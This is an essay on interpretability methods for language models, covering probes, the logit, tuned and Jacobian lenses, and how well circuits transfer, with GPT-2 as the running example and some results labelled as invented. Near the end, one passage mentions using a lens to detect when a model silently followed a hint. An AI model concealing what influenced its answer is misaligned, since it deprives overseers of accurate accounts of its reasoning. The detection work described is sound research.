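Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needed far more examples or a far more complicated rule. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include this effort in the score. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits.

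In the simpler version, the online code, Alice sends a first block of labels without any help from a probe. She and Bob both train the same probe on that block, and she uses its probabilities to send the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1, given their activations)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. With invented costs for the 8,000 training sentences, the calculation might look like this:

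| Labels sent | Labels already available for training | Bits per label, singular or plural | Bits per label, coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Total: 8,000 | | 3,200 bits | 7,490 bits |

Without any probe, the labels would cost 8,000 bits. The real labels are much cheaper because the probe finds the pattern early. Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which charges for the probe's weights directly:

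L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and KL measures how far β is from α. The second term is the average code length of the labels y given the activations x, with weights drawn from β.

On ELMo's word vectors, a large probe was more accurate for random labels (96.3%) than for real parts of speech (93.7%). The online code ranked the tasks sensibly, using 302,000 bits for the random labels and 173,000 for the real ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on these vectors, and description length ranked the two tasks correctly for all ten, while accuracy ranked them wrongly for eight. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly. In another part-of-speech experiment, a probe of ELMo's first layer was 97.8% accurate with trained weights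 and 95.7% with random ones, but the description was about 50% longer for the random network. *Pareto Probing* (2020) proposes reporting a probe's accuracy and complexity together, because researchers can game either one alone.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. If the aim of probing is to find out how much information a representation R holds about a property T, the natural measure is mutual information:

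I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, which is one bit when singular and plural are equally common, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. The network computes R from the sentence S, and processing cannot add information, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If every sentence produces different activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S) as well, and the two quantities are equal.

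By this argument, GPT-2's activation at "bridge" holds exactly as much information about the subject's number as the words "The painters near the old bridge". The same is true at every layer, and even with random weights, provided that different texts still give different activations. A perfect probe would do equally well in all these cases, so its accuracy would measure a property of English rather than of GPT-2. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it, and that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find. They also object to control tasks, arguing that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so a good probe should not be penalised for it.

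The experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show where the theory stops being useful. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in 11 languages. BERT's activations should hold at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors. But the estimates for BERT were higher in only five languages, by at most 8.8% of the total uncertainty, and slightly lower in the other six, so the probes evidently failed to extract all the information. Pimentel and colleagues recognise this and recommend that future research define how easy information is to extract.

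Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the theorem but reject mutual information as the goal. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the original, yet only one of them is any use to a reader without the key. They instead measure usable information relative to a chosen family of probes V, such as all linear probes:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

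H_V is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can achieve. If the best linear probe for plural subjects has a loss of 0.25 bits per sentence, then layer 6 contains 0.75 bits of linearly usable information out of a possible 1 bit. Computation can increase the amount of usable information, so it can differ between layers and between trained and untrained networks.

This seems to me the right answer for GPT-2 in particular, except that the choice of V needs a justification.

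Every block after the probed layer reads the residual stream by applying LayerNorm and then multiplying by a matrix. Information that a linear probe finds along a direction in the residual stream is therefore easy for the rest of the network to pick up.

Hewitt and colleagues also measure what an activation adds to a simpler baseline B, such as the input vector for the same word. They train one probe on the activation and B together and another on B alone, then subtract the second score from the first. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, ordinary probing had suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Their comparison showed that the part available from the input vector fades, while the part that comes from context lasts much longer. When probing for plural subjects, B could be the input vector for "bridge", which should not help the probe if the researcher has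 balanced the sentences properly.

### Does the model use the information?

A network can carry information that its task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence had a singular subject, so the subject's number could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the subject's number from one recurrent network with 78.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 79.5% when the network was trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

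Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random vectors, accuracy for the same type of network, trained on the full data, fell from 76.5% to 67.7%. But it remained above chance, and was about the same whether or not the training data made grammatical number useful. In an artificial task with strings of "a" and "b", a network even retained information about a "c" inserted at random into half of the strings.

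None of these networks was a transformer, and GPT-2's training does reward keeping track of the subject's number. But that doesn't show that the copy at layer 6 is the one that affects the verb.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by deleting information from BERT. They trained a linear probe and removed the direction it relied on. For a probe with a single weight vector w, this means replacing each activation h with

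h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

so that w · h′ = 0. They then trained a new probe on the altered activations, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a linear probe did hardly better than always guessing the commonest label. Finally, they let BERT predict words from what was left. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

The table gives results for BERT's last layer when the word to be predicted was visible in the input. Before any removal, BERT got about 94% of the words right.

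| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe could find the start of a phrase quite well, but deleting that information did no harm, while deleting part-of-speech information did a great deal of harm. Across all six properties studied, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was only about 0.09, although six points are too few to establish that the two are unrelated.

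Deletion can overstate or understate how much a model relies on a property. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them leaves only 30, and the collapse in the last row is weak evidence about grammatical relations in particular. The deleted directions may also carry other properties that correlate with the target. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its last step. Word prediction recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations.

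A model may still use a property even if deleting it has no effect. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may reconstruct the property from what remains. After part-of-speech information was removed from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes of later layers still came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. GPT-2 small may also compensate, as its backup heads did in the circuit for names. The effect of a deletion also depends on the layer and the task. Removing information about where phrases start made no difference at BERT's last layer, but when BERT had to guess a hidden word, removing that information from some of the middle layers slightly hurt its performance.

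Researchers now often change information instead of deleting it. For a sentence with a plural subject, the researcher could reflect layer 6's activation across the probe's boundary:

h′ = h − 2((w · h + b) / ‖w‖²) w

The probe's score for h′ is the negative of its score for h, so its prediction changes from plural to singular. The researcher then runs the remaining layers and checks whether log[P("were") / P("was")] falls. If it does, and a change of the same size in a random direction has no such effect, GPT-2's verb prediction depends on this direction. Activation patching instead replaces the whole activation with one from "The painter near the old bridge". This keeps the activation realistic but changes every feature that differs between the two sentences, so it provides less evidence about the probe's direction.

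### What a valid probe has to show now

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, combine several of these demands in a study of probes that distinguish true statements from false ones. They list five criteria:

- Correlation: the probe works on new examples from the dataset it was trained on.
- Generalisation: it works on datasets about other subjects.
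- Manipulation: moving activations along its direction changes the model's output.
- Locality: the change mainly affects the relevant words.
- Selectivity, which plays little part in their main results.

One study tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so a model should treat them as neither true nor false. Ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified these as one or the other. This is partly to be expected, since the probes were trained on only two categories, but it shows that a confident classification may reflect the choice of labels. A singular-or-plural probe would likewise have to choose one for "The sheep near the old bridge", even though the words so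 far leave the number open.

To test manipulation and locality together, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad stopped each statement before the decisive word and moved the last activation forwards or backwards along the probe's direction. They recorded the change Δ in the log-probability of the correct word c and of a random word r, and calculated

β = (Δc⁺ − Δc⁻) − (Δr⁺ − Δr⁻)

The measured effect is zero if the intervention affects all words alike. After scaling, the average effect was 0.439 for the paper's own probe, which uses every token of a statement, and 0.155 for a common probe based on the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. A third probe, TTPD, reached 0.411 but did poorly on other datasets, so a direction can affect the output and still be a poor general indicator of truth.

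*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compares what a probe can read from a model with what the model does on the same sentences. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. A model that picks the nearest noun will get the second type wrong. The researchers wrote 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German and tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They recorded the models' answers, trained linear probes, and used a lens, which multiplies an intermediate activation by the model's unembedding matrix to see which name scores higher.

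The largest gap was in Qwen3-0.6B Instruct. When asked who leaves in sentences of the "promised" type, it was right 25% of the time, while the lens reached 66.7% and the probe 90.3%. Averaged over languages and sentence types, the probe did at least as well as the lens in all seven models, and the lens did at least as well as the models' answers. The method partly favours this order, because the lens and probe scores come from whichever layer did best.

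Lu and colleagues then held out each main verb in turn, so that the probe could not memorise that "promised" goes with John. In the six smaller models, including the one with the largest gap, accuracy on the "promised" type fell by at least 30 points. Those probes had largely learned which verb goes with which answer. Only Qwen3-14B Instruct passed, with accuracy falling from 95.8% to 94.4%. This model still chose the right paraphrase for only 58.3% of "promised" sentences, but it was right 93.8% of the time in a forced-choice test averaged over both orders of the answer options. The evidence that models contain information they don't express is therefore weaker than the reported gap suggests, because the probe is doubtful in the small model and the gap in the large one depends heavily on the prompt.

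Their interventions are more informative for GPT-2. In Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, moving activations along the probe's direction corrected none of the wrong answers. Patching in activations from other sentences helped most at layer 26, ten layers after the probe's best layer. In two models that, like GPT-2, have no instruction tuning, patching worked best at or near the probe's best layer. Even so, a researcher who finds no effect at layer 6 of GPT-2 small should try other layers before concluding that the model does not use the subject's number.

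### The plural-subject result after each check

Suppose that the researcher runs all the checks on GPT-2 small, with the invented results below. The conclusion changes as follows.

| Check | Result | Conclusion about GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| New sentences | 95% correct | A linear probe can tell singular from plural subjects at layer 6 in sentences of this kind. |
| Coin-flip labels and unseen nouns | 70% on coin flips, 93% on unseen nouns | The probe relies mainly on something that plural nouns have in common, not on a memorised list. |
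| Random weights | 80% correct | Training made the subject's number easier to read than it is in a random network. |
| Description length | 3,200 bits, against 7,490 for coin flips | A linear probe can learn the pattern from fairly few examples. |
| Reflected activations | The preferred verb changes in 70% of sentences, against 2% for random directions | The choice between "was" and "were" depends partly on this direction at layer 6. |

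If reflecting the activations had made no difference, the researcher could still say that layer 6 contains the subject's number in an accessible form, but not that GPT-2 uses it there. The results in the table support the claim that the one copy of GPT-2 small that OpenAI published represents the subject's number along a direction at layer 6 and uses it to choose the verb in sentences like the one about the painters.

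## Would another method or other test sentences give the same answer?

The invented study's evidence that GPT-2 small represents the subject's number comes from one kind of probe and one sentence pattern. The researcher chose both from many possibilities, so each is a sample of one, as the model is. Another method might find nothing at layer 6, and the same method might identify different parts of the network with other sentences. A method can also work on GPT-2 and fail on Llama, and it is easy to mistake that failure for a difference between the models.

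### Three lenses

A lens turns an activation from the middle of the network into a ranked list of vocabulary items. The three lenses described here use the model's unembedding matrix U, so they need no labelled sentences.

A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the first of them, the logit lens, in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. Let h be the residual stream after some layer. The later layers each add an update to it, and the model computes its output from the sum:

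final scores = LayerNorm[h + all later updates] U

The logit lens leaves the later updates out:

logit lens(h) = LayerNorm[h] U

After a softmax, these scores are the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a trained correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = LayerNorm[Ah + b] U

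In GPT-2 small, A is a 768 by 768 matrix and b is a vector of 768 numbers. Training adjusts A and b, but not the model, to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities on ordinary text.

The newest of the three is the Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the model's derivatives. If an activation at position t changes slightly, the final residual stream changes at t and at every later position t′. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, records how much each entry of the final vector changes for a small change in each entry of h. The lens uses the average of these matrices over all pairs of positions and about 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each:

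J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(this layer, t), for t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h) = LayerNorm[Jh] U

If J is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The tuned lens also reduces to the logit lens if A is the identity matrix and b is zero.

All three lenses are closely related to the linear probe. Suppose a researcher applies a lens at "bridge" in "The painters near the old bridge" and asks whether "were" scores higher than "was". Let d be the column of U for "were" minus the column for "was". Ignoring LayerNorm and constants, each lens computes a dot product with h, as a probe does, but without weights trained on labelled sentences.

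| Method | Weights that separate "were" from "was" | Where the weights come from |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | w | Sentences labelled singular or plural |
| Logit lens | d | The unembedding matrix alone |
| Tuned lens | Aᵀd | A fit to the model's final predictions |
| Jacobian lens | Jᵀd | The model's average derivatives |

These four directions need not be similar, so the methods can give different answers for the same activation. The probe's training searches every direction for one that separates the sentences, while each lens tests only one. If a lens finds nothing at layer 6, the activation may still encode the subject's number along another direction.

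### The logit lens and gradual prediction

Most of the examples in nostalgebraist's post come from running GPT-2 XL on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right general type, and by the middle of the network the model's eventual top choice was usually near the top of the list. For example, after "model with 175", the lens showed "million" before the model's final prediction, a comma (the correct word was "billion"). nostalgebraist concluded that GPT forms a fairly good guess partway through and then refines it. The intermediate readings almost never looked like the input token, and nostalgebraist speculated that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space".

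The post explains why another model might give a different picture. A network could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate the residual stream at every layer. It would lose no information, yet the logit lens would produce gibberish, because U fits only the coordinates of the final layer. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 keeps roughly the same coordinates throughout. Each block adds to the vector instead of replacing it, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours many small changes over one large one. Both make stable coordinates more likely but don't guarantee them.

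Other models were much harder to read with the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues show an example from GPT-Neo 2.7B in which the lens gives nothing interpretable before layer 21, even with nostalgebraist's improved version, which runs the model's last layer before applying U. In BLOOM 560M and OPT-125M, the lens often ranked the input token first in more than half of the layers, whereas the post reported the opposite for GPT-2. Size cannot explain the difference, because OPT-125M is almost exactly the size of GPT-2 small.

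Belrose and colleagues also measured the lens's bias by averaging its probability for each vocabulary item over a large body of text and comparing the result with the same average for the model's final output. For most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. The lens favoured some words regardless of the text, so it is hard to interpret changes in its output from layer to layer as changes in the model's prediction.

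Someone who had used the logit lens only on GPT-2 would have concluded that transformers in general produce readable predictions at every layer. That result was partly due to how well the method suits GPT-2.

Much of the gradual change reappears with the tuned lens. In every model family that Belrose and colleagues tested, it predicted text better than the logit lens, and its predictions tended to converge smoothly on the final output. However, they trained the lens at every layer to match the final output, so it may extract the answer from clues in an early layer before the model has computed it. Gurnee and colleagues found a sign of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect, and its advantage came from the constant b, which is the same for every text. A smooth curve from such a lens is therefore weak evidence that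 the early layers are making predictions.

Better evidence comes from a test that doesn't depend on a lens. Belrose and colleagues compared each layer's update in Pythia 6.9B with the direction that would most quickly increase the model's prediction error. At every layer, at least 95% of updates pointed at least slightly away from that direction. The alignment was weak, with a cosine never above 0.05 in absolute value, but well beyond what random vectors would give. They also removed the layers one at a time, and only removing the first did serious damage. So in at least one other model family, layers tend to improve the prediction step by step. This is a weaker claim than the one the logit lens suggested, because an update can reduce the error even if the top prediction afterwards isn't a sensible word.

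Researchers sometimes drop this distinction when they cite the work. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites both the GPT-2 post and the tuned lens paper for the claim that lenses have shown predictions to be refined gradually across layers. It doesn't mention that the GPT-2 post's method failed on several later models.

Belrose and colleagues also got different results from different models when they used lenses to edit them. They identified the vectors in OPT-125M's feed-forward blocks that were most associated with toxic words and switched them off. The share of toxic continuations fell from 50% to 43% when they chose 20 vectors with the logit lens, and to 39% with the tuned lens. The same edit made no significant difference to GPT-2 medium, a small GPT-Neo or two Pythia models, so OPT-125M was the unrepresentative model in this test.

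### The Jacobian lens and unspoken steps

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the Jacobian lens describes how an activation influences the model's outputs, whereas the two older lenses mainly estimate which token comes next. Gurnee and colleagues use it to look for concepts that are involved in the model's computation but have not appeared in its output.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face site, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", and the model has to identify the animal before it can continue with the number of legs. The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" from layer 21 and ranks it first in layers 22 to 24. The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the lens directions for "spider" and "ant" in a similar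 prompt, and the answer changed from 8 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required an intermediate concept that appeared neither in the text nor as the next token. The Jacobian lens found these concepts most reliably on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. The tuned lens came last. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard the Jacobian lens's weaker prediction as a feature, since they did not design it to anticipate the output.

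In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, Nanda explains why the tuned and Jacobian lenses differ even though both apply one matrix per layer. The tuned lens is fitted to what usually appears at the end of the network when a concept appears in the middle, so if thoughts about basketball are often followed by thoughts about Chicago, its output will include Chicago too. The Jacobian lens uses a derivative, which measures the effect of a tiny increase in the concept, too small to trigger the later steps that would produce Chicago. Nanda adds that most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from including later positions, and that versions restricted to a single position were only slightly better.

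The averaging also determines what the lens can miss. Let v be a direction in the residual stream, with length 1. Ostrow and colleagues show that the averaged matrix responds to it with strength

‖Jv‖ = a × ρ(positions) × ρ(contexts)

Here a is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The first is high if the effect is similar across later positions, and the second is high if it is similar across texts. A direction can have large effects in individual sentences and still nearly vanish from J, because effects that point different ways cancel in the average. In four open models, the lens's highest-ranked directions scored better than random directions on all three factors.

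Ostrow and colleagues give a document's topic as an example of information that stays constant across positions, and a word's type as an example of information that changes quickly. The subject's number in the painters sentence may be closer to a word's type, because it matters a great deal for the verb right after "bridge" but much less for most later words. The Jacobian lens could therefore give a weak reading for "were" at layer 6 even though a probe finds the subject's number there and an intervention shows that GPT-2 uses it.

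### A replication on GPT-2

In September 2026 a self-described beginner posted a test of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 to an online forum. For 60 prompts, the test compared how high the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's top-ranked token at each layer. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, where the two lenses virtually tied at the remaining layer.

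In GPT-2 small, the logit lens typically ranked the token between 1st and 43rd at every layer. The Jacobian lens ranked it in the thousands in the early layers and between about 5th and 38th in the last two. The logit lens also did better at predicting each of the next five tokens from layer 9. Its lead was 8 to 9 nats, which means it gave those tokens a probability several thousand times higher.

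The author ran some sensible checks. With J set to the identity matrix, the code gave exactly the same output as the logit lens, and its derivatives matched the measured effects of small changes to the network. The first fit used only 30 text sequences, but a second with 150 gave nearly the same result. Sample size is probably not the main problem. Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 sequences were enough for the lens to outperform competing methods on Sonnet 4.5, and Nanda's team used 25 to reproduce several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. However, so few may not be enough for GPT-2.

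Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence during fitting mattered more, improving the Jacobian lens's typical rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. Gurnee and colleagues had also tried leaving out the first few tokens on Sonnet 4.5 and saw no meaningful improvement. GPT-2 seems more sensitive to this choice, perhaps because a few dimensions of its residual stream take extreme values. Even with the best setting, the Jacobian lens lost at every layer.

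The main weakness of the replication is the choice of score. The Jacobian lens had already done worst on Sonnet 4.5 at ranking the model's next token, so the forum result on that test agrees with Anthropic's. The test of the next five tokens is closer to the lens's purpose, and the large gap there counts against the lens. But a lens output of "spider" would also fail that test if the model continued with "eight legs" and never named the animal.

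The post also shows how misleading such scores can be. After all but the largest 1% of the entries in J were set to zero, the Jacobian lens scored best at 7 of 11 layers. But its top predictions across all 60 prompts were just nine different tokens, all generic filler, so it was scoring well by predicting common tokens regardless of the text. The post misreads a remark by Belrose and colleagues that some results did not generalise to other models. It cites this as evidence that the logit lens is unusually strong on GPT-2, but the remark is about their toxicity edits.

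The replication is decent evidence that the logit lens is better than the Jacobian lens for reading next-token predictions from the two smaller GPT-2 models. It provides very little evidence about whether the Jacobian lens can find intermediate steps that the models don't output. Testing that would require questions that GPT-2 small can answer only by using an intermediate concept, and such a small model may not answer many of them. Nanda recommends matching the difficulty of the test to the model for this reason.

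Using the Jacobian lens would take little computing power. According to the online tutorial *The Jacobian lens*, fitting the lens to a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters took about 11 hours on a laptop. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* page offers lenses already fitted to 36 models, so the same tests could be run on several model families.

The two lenses can also disagree in larger models. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) uses each lens to calculate a score called loudness for every token. In GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the rank correlation between the two versions of the score was between 0.32 and 0.60, so the lenses picked out different tokens as the most important. In the Qwen model, the logit lens version was flat from layer 0 to layer 33 and gave no useful information about depth. A researcher who concluded from this that the model has no preferred layer for the property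 would be mistaking a limitation of the lens for a fact about the model.

### Other wordings of the same task

The choice of sentences raises the same problem for circuits. The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small picks out the right name in a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found the circuit in 2022 using sentences built from templates like this one. In 2024 uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reported that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour well on average but fails systematically on some ordinary inputs of the same kind.

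Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested how well such circuits work on sentences other than those used to find them. They wrote several versions of four tasks, changing the grammar, the number of people or objects, or the type of word. For the names task, they added a third person in one version and replaced names with single letters in another. For each version, they used a standard algorithm and 600 prompts to rank the model's connections by importance, and took the top 5% as the circuit. They then tested each circuit on 200 new prompts from its own version and from the others.

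To measure how well a circuit C works, they calculated its faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

The quantity m is the difference between the scores for the right answer and a wrong one, and G is the whole model. For m(C), the researchers replaced the activity in every connection outside the circuit with activity from a prompt that calls for the wrong answer. For m(∅), they replaced the activity in every connection. A circuit that does everything the model does scores 1, and one that contributes nothing scores 0. A circuit failed to transfer to another version if its score there was lower than that of the version's own circuit by more than the expected noise.

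| Task | Model | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Indirect object | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Indirect object | Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | All three | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Finding which object is in a box | Llama and Qwen | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | Llama | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 43 | 86 | 7 |

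Only 43 of 136 pairs transferred in both directions. For the names task, none of the seven pairs did so in GPT-2 small, compared with one and two in the two larger models. Seven pairs are too few to show that GPT-2 small is worse than the larger models, but they are enough to cast doubt on the phrase "the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small", because what the algorithm finds depends on how the researcher words the sentences.

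The total is hard to interpret because about three quarters of the pairs come from the box task. A typical prompt in that task lists a few objects and the box that holds each one, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on new questions of that type and only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Other failures may be much smaller, since any drop beyond the noise counts as a failure. One-way transfer is also ambiguous, because the circuit for three people may contain everything needed for two, or the two circuits may just overlap.

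Sequence completion, the task that induction heads perform, transferred perfectly in all three models, including GPT-2 small. Whether results depend on wording therefore varies by task, and a researcher cannot know in advance whether a given task's results will.

A circuit can score high on faithfulness even when it combines two separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues ran the algorithm in Llama on an equal mix of addition and the box task. It returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as good as the circuits found for each task separately. Those separate circuits were almost useless on each other's task, with scores of 0.12 and −0.17. Of the connections in the combined circuit, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 70% in only one of them and 2% in neither.

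### Different circuits, one mechanism?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The study kept the task and prompt format fixed and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The main task was to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. In each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the study ran a circuit-discovery algorithm three times on each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits.

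The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and contained different connections. But connections found only in one frequency band's circuit also helped with the other bands, and activations from one band could replace those from another. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of circuit performance. Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialisation, and they found different circuits even when they repeated the search within a single band. A model often has several routes for the same information, so an algorithm that removes connections one by one keeps some routes and drops others more or less arbitrarily.

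To check whether these tests can detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six models, they first confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same tests then detected the difference.

The paper also repeats the main parts of its study using subject-verb agreement, the task in the painters sentence. The circuits again differed between bands, and the shared core recovered nearly all of the accuracy in all five models. This is encouraging for the invented study, since replacing "painters" with a rare noun such as "cartographers" probably wouldn't lead to a new mechanism, at least in Pythia.

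The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Makou and colleagues changed the frequency of words, while Rai and colleagues changed grammar and complexity. Both found that circuits transfer in their most similar tasks, which involve copying from a repeated sequence. Rai and colleagues based their case mainly on whether circuits work on other versions of a task, which is the test that Makou and colleagues recommend. They could have learned little from overlap alone, measured as the share of two circuits' combined connections that both contain. The median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred both ways and 55% for pairs that transferred only one way.

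Still, the later study weakens the earlier one in one respect, because Rai and colleagues estimated noise by resampling their test prompts, which leaves out the variation from rerunning the discovery algorithm on new prompts. Some of the 86 one-way results may reflect an arbitrary choice between equivalent routes. The seven pairs that failed both ways are stronger evidence of different mechanisms, and one of them is the names task in GPT-2 small.

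Makou and colleagues warn that many studies test a circuit while keeping every outgoing connection from its components, including connections that the algorithm did not select. In their experiments, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit tested this way could seem to transfer to new wordings, or to a new model, because of the extra connections.

### A flawed probe fails in every model

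Even when several model families give the same result, the choice of probe and test sentences still matters. Suppose that, to make the task in the painters study harder, the researcher always gives the second noun the opposite number from the subject, as in "The painters near the old bridge" and "The painter near the old bridges". A probe at the last token before the verb can then get the subject's number right by detecting only the number of the second noun, because a singular second noun always means a plural subject, and vice versa.

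Such a probe might score 99% on new sentences from the same set. On "The painters near the old bridges", it would output "singular", and its accuracy on sentences with matching nouns could fall close to zero. If the researcher then repeated the study on Pythia, Llama and Qwen, the probe would reach about 99% in each model and fail on the matching-noun sentences in each, because any competent language model represents the number of the noun it has just read. Anyone who saw only the 99% scores would take the agreement as strong evidence that all these models keep track of the subject.

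Real probes fail in a similar way. The probes that Lu and colleagues trained on "promised" and "told" lost much of their accuracy on unseen verbs in six of seven models, across three model families. Every model represents the verb, so a probe trained on any of them could learn the shortcut of matching verbs to answers.

Testing more models helps to show whether a result depends on GPT-2's weights, design or training, but not whether it comes from an error in the labels or sentences, because the researcher reuses the same data for each model. Control tasks with random labels would also miss this error, because it is a real pattern in the data.

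A classifier that sees only the words can help to detect such a shortcut. In a comment on Nanda's review, a reader describes using the Jacobian lens on Qwen 2.5 7B to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a classifier based on word counts scored 0.690, a difference smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. For the painters study, a classifier that saw only the last noun would score 100% on the flawed sentences. Adding sentences in which both nouns are singular or both are plural would remove the shortcut, and the researcher could test these sentences on GPT-2 small before running a second model.

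## Would another training run of GPT-2 give the same answer?

If the test sentences are sound, the smallest generalisation beyond OpenAI's checkpoint is to a copy of GPT-2 small with the same design, data and settings but a different random seed. The seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the texts. Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's training, so they mostly study the Stanford replications of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. Stanford trained each model five times on OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText. The other main source is Pythia, which has ten training runs at each of its five smallest sizes.

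### Different weights, identical predictions

Two runs could end with different weights and still make exactly the same predictions. The feed-forward block turns a vector x into g(xA)B, and each of the 3,072 numbers in g(xA) is the activation of one neuron. Let P be a matrix that only reorders the entries of a vector. The function g acts on each entry separately, so it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it, and g(xAP) = g(xA)P. The transpose Pᵀ puts the entries back in their old order, so PPᵀ = I. If we replace A with AP and B with PᵀB, the block computes

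g(xAP)PᵀB = g(xA)PPᵀB = g(xA)B

which is what it computed before. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) gives the same argument for networks with any number of hidden layers. The number of possible orders for the neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small has more than 9,000 digits.

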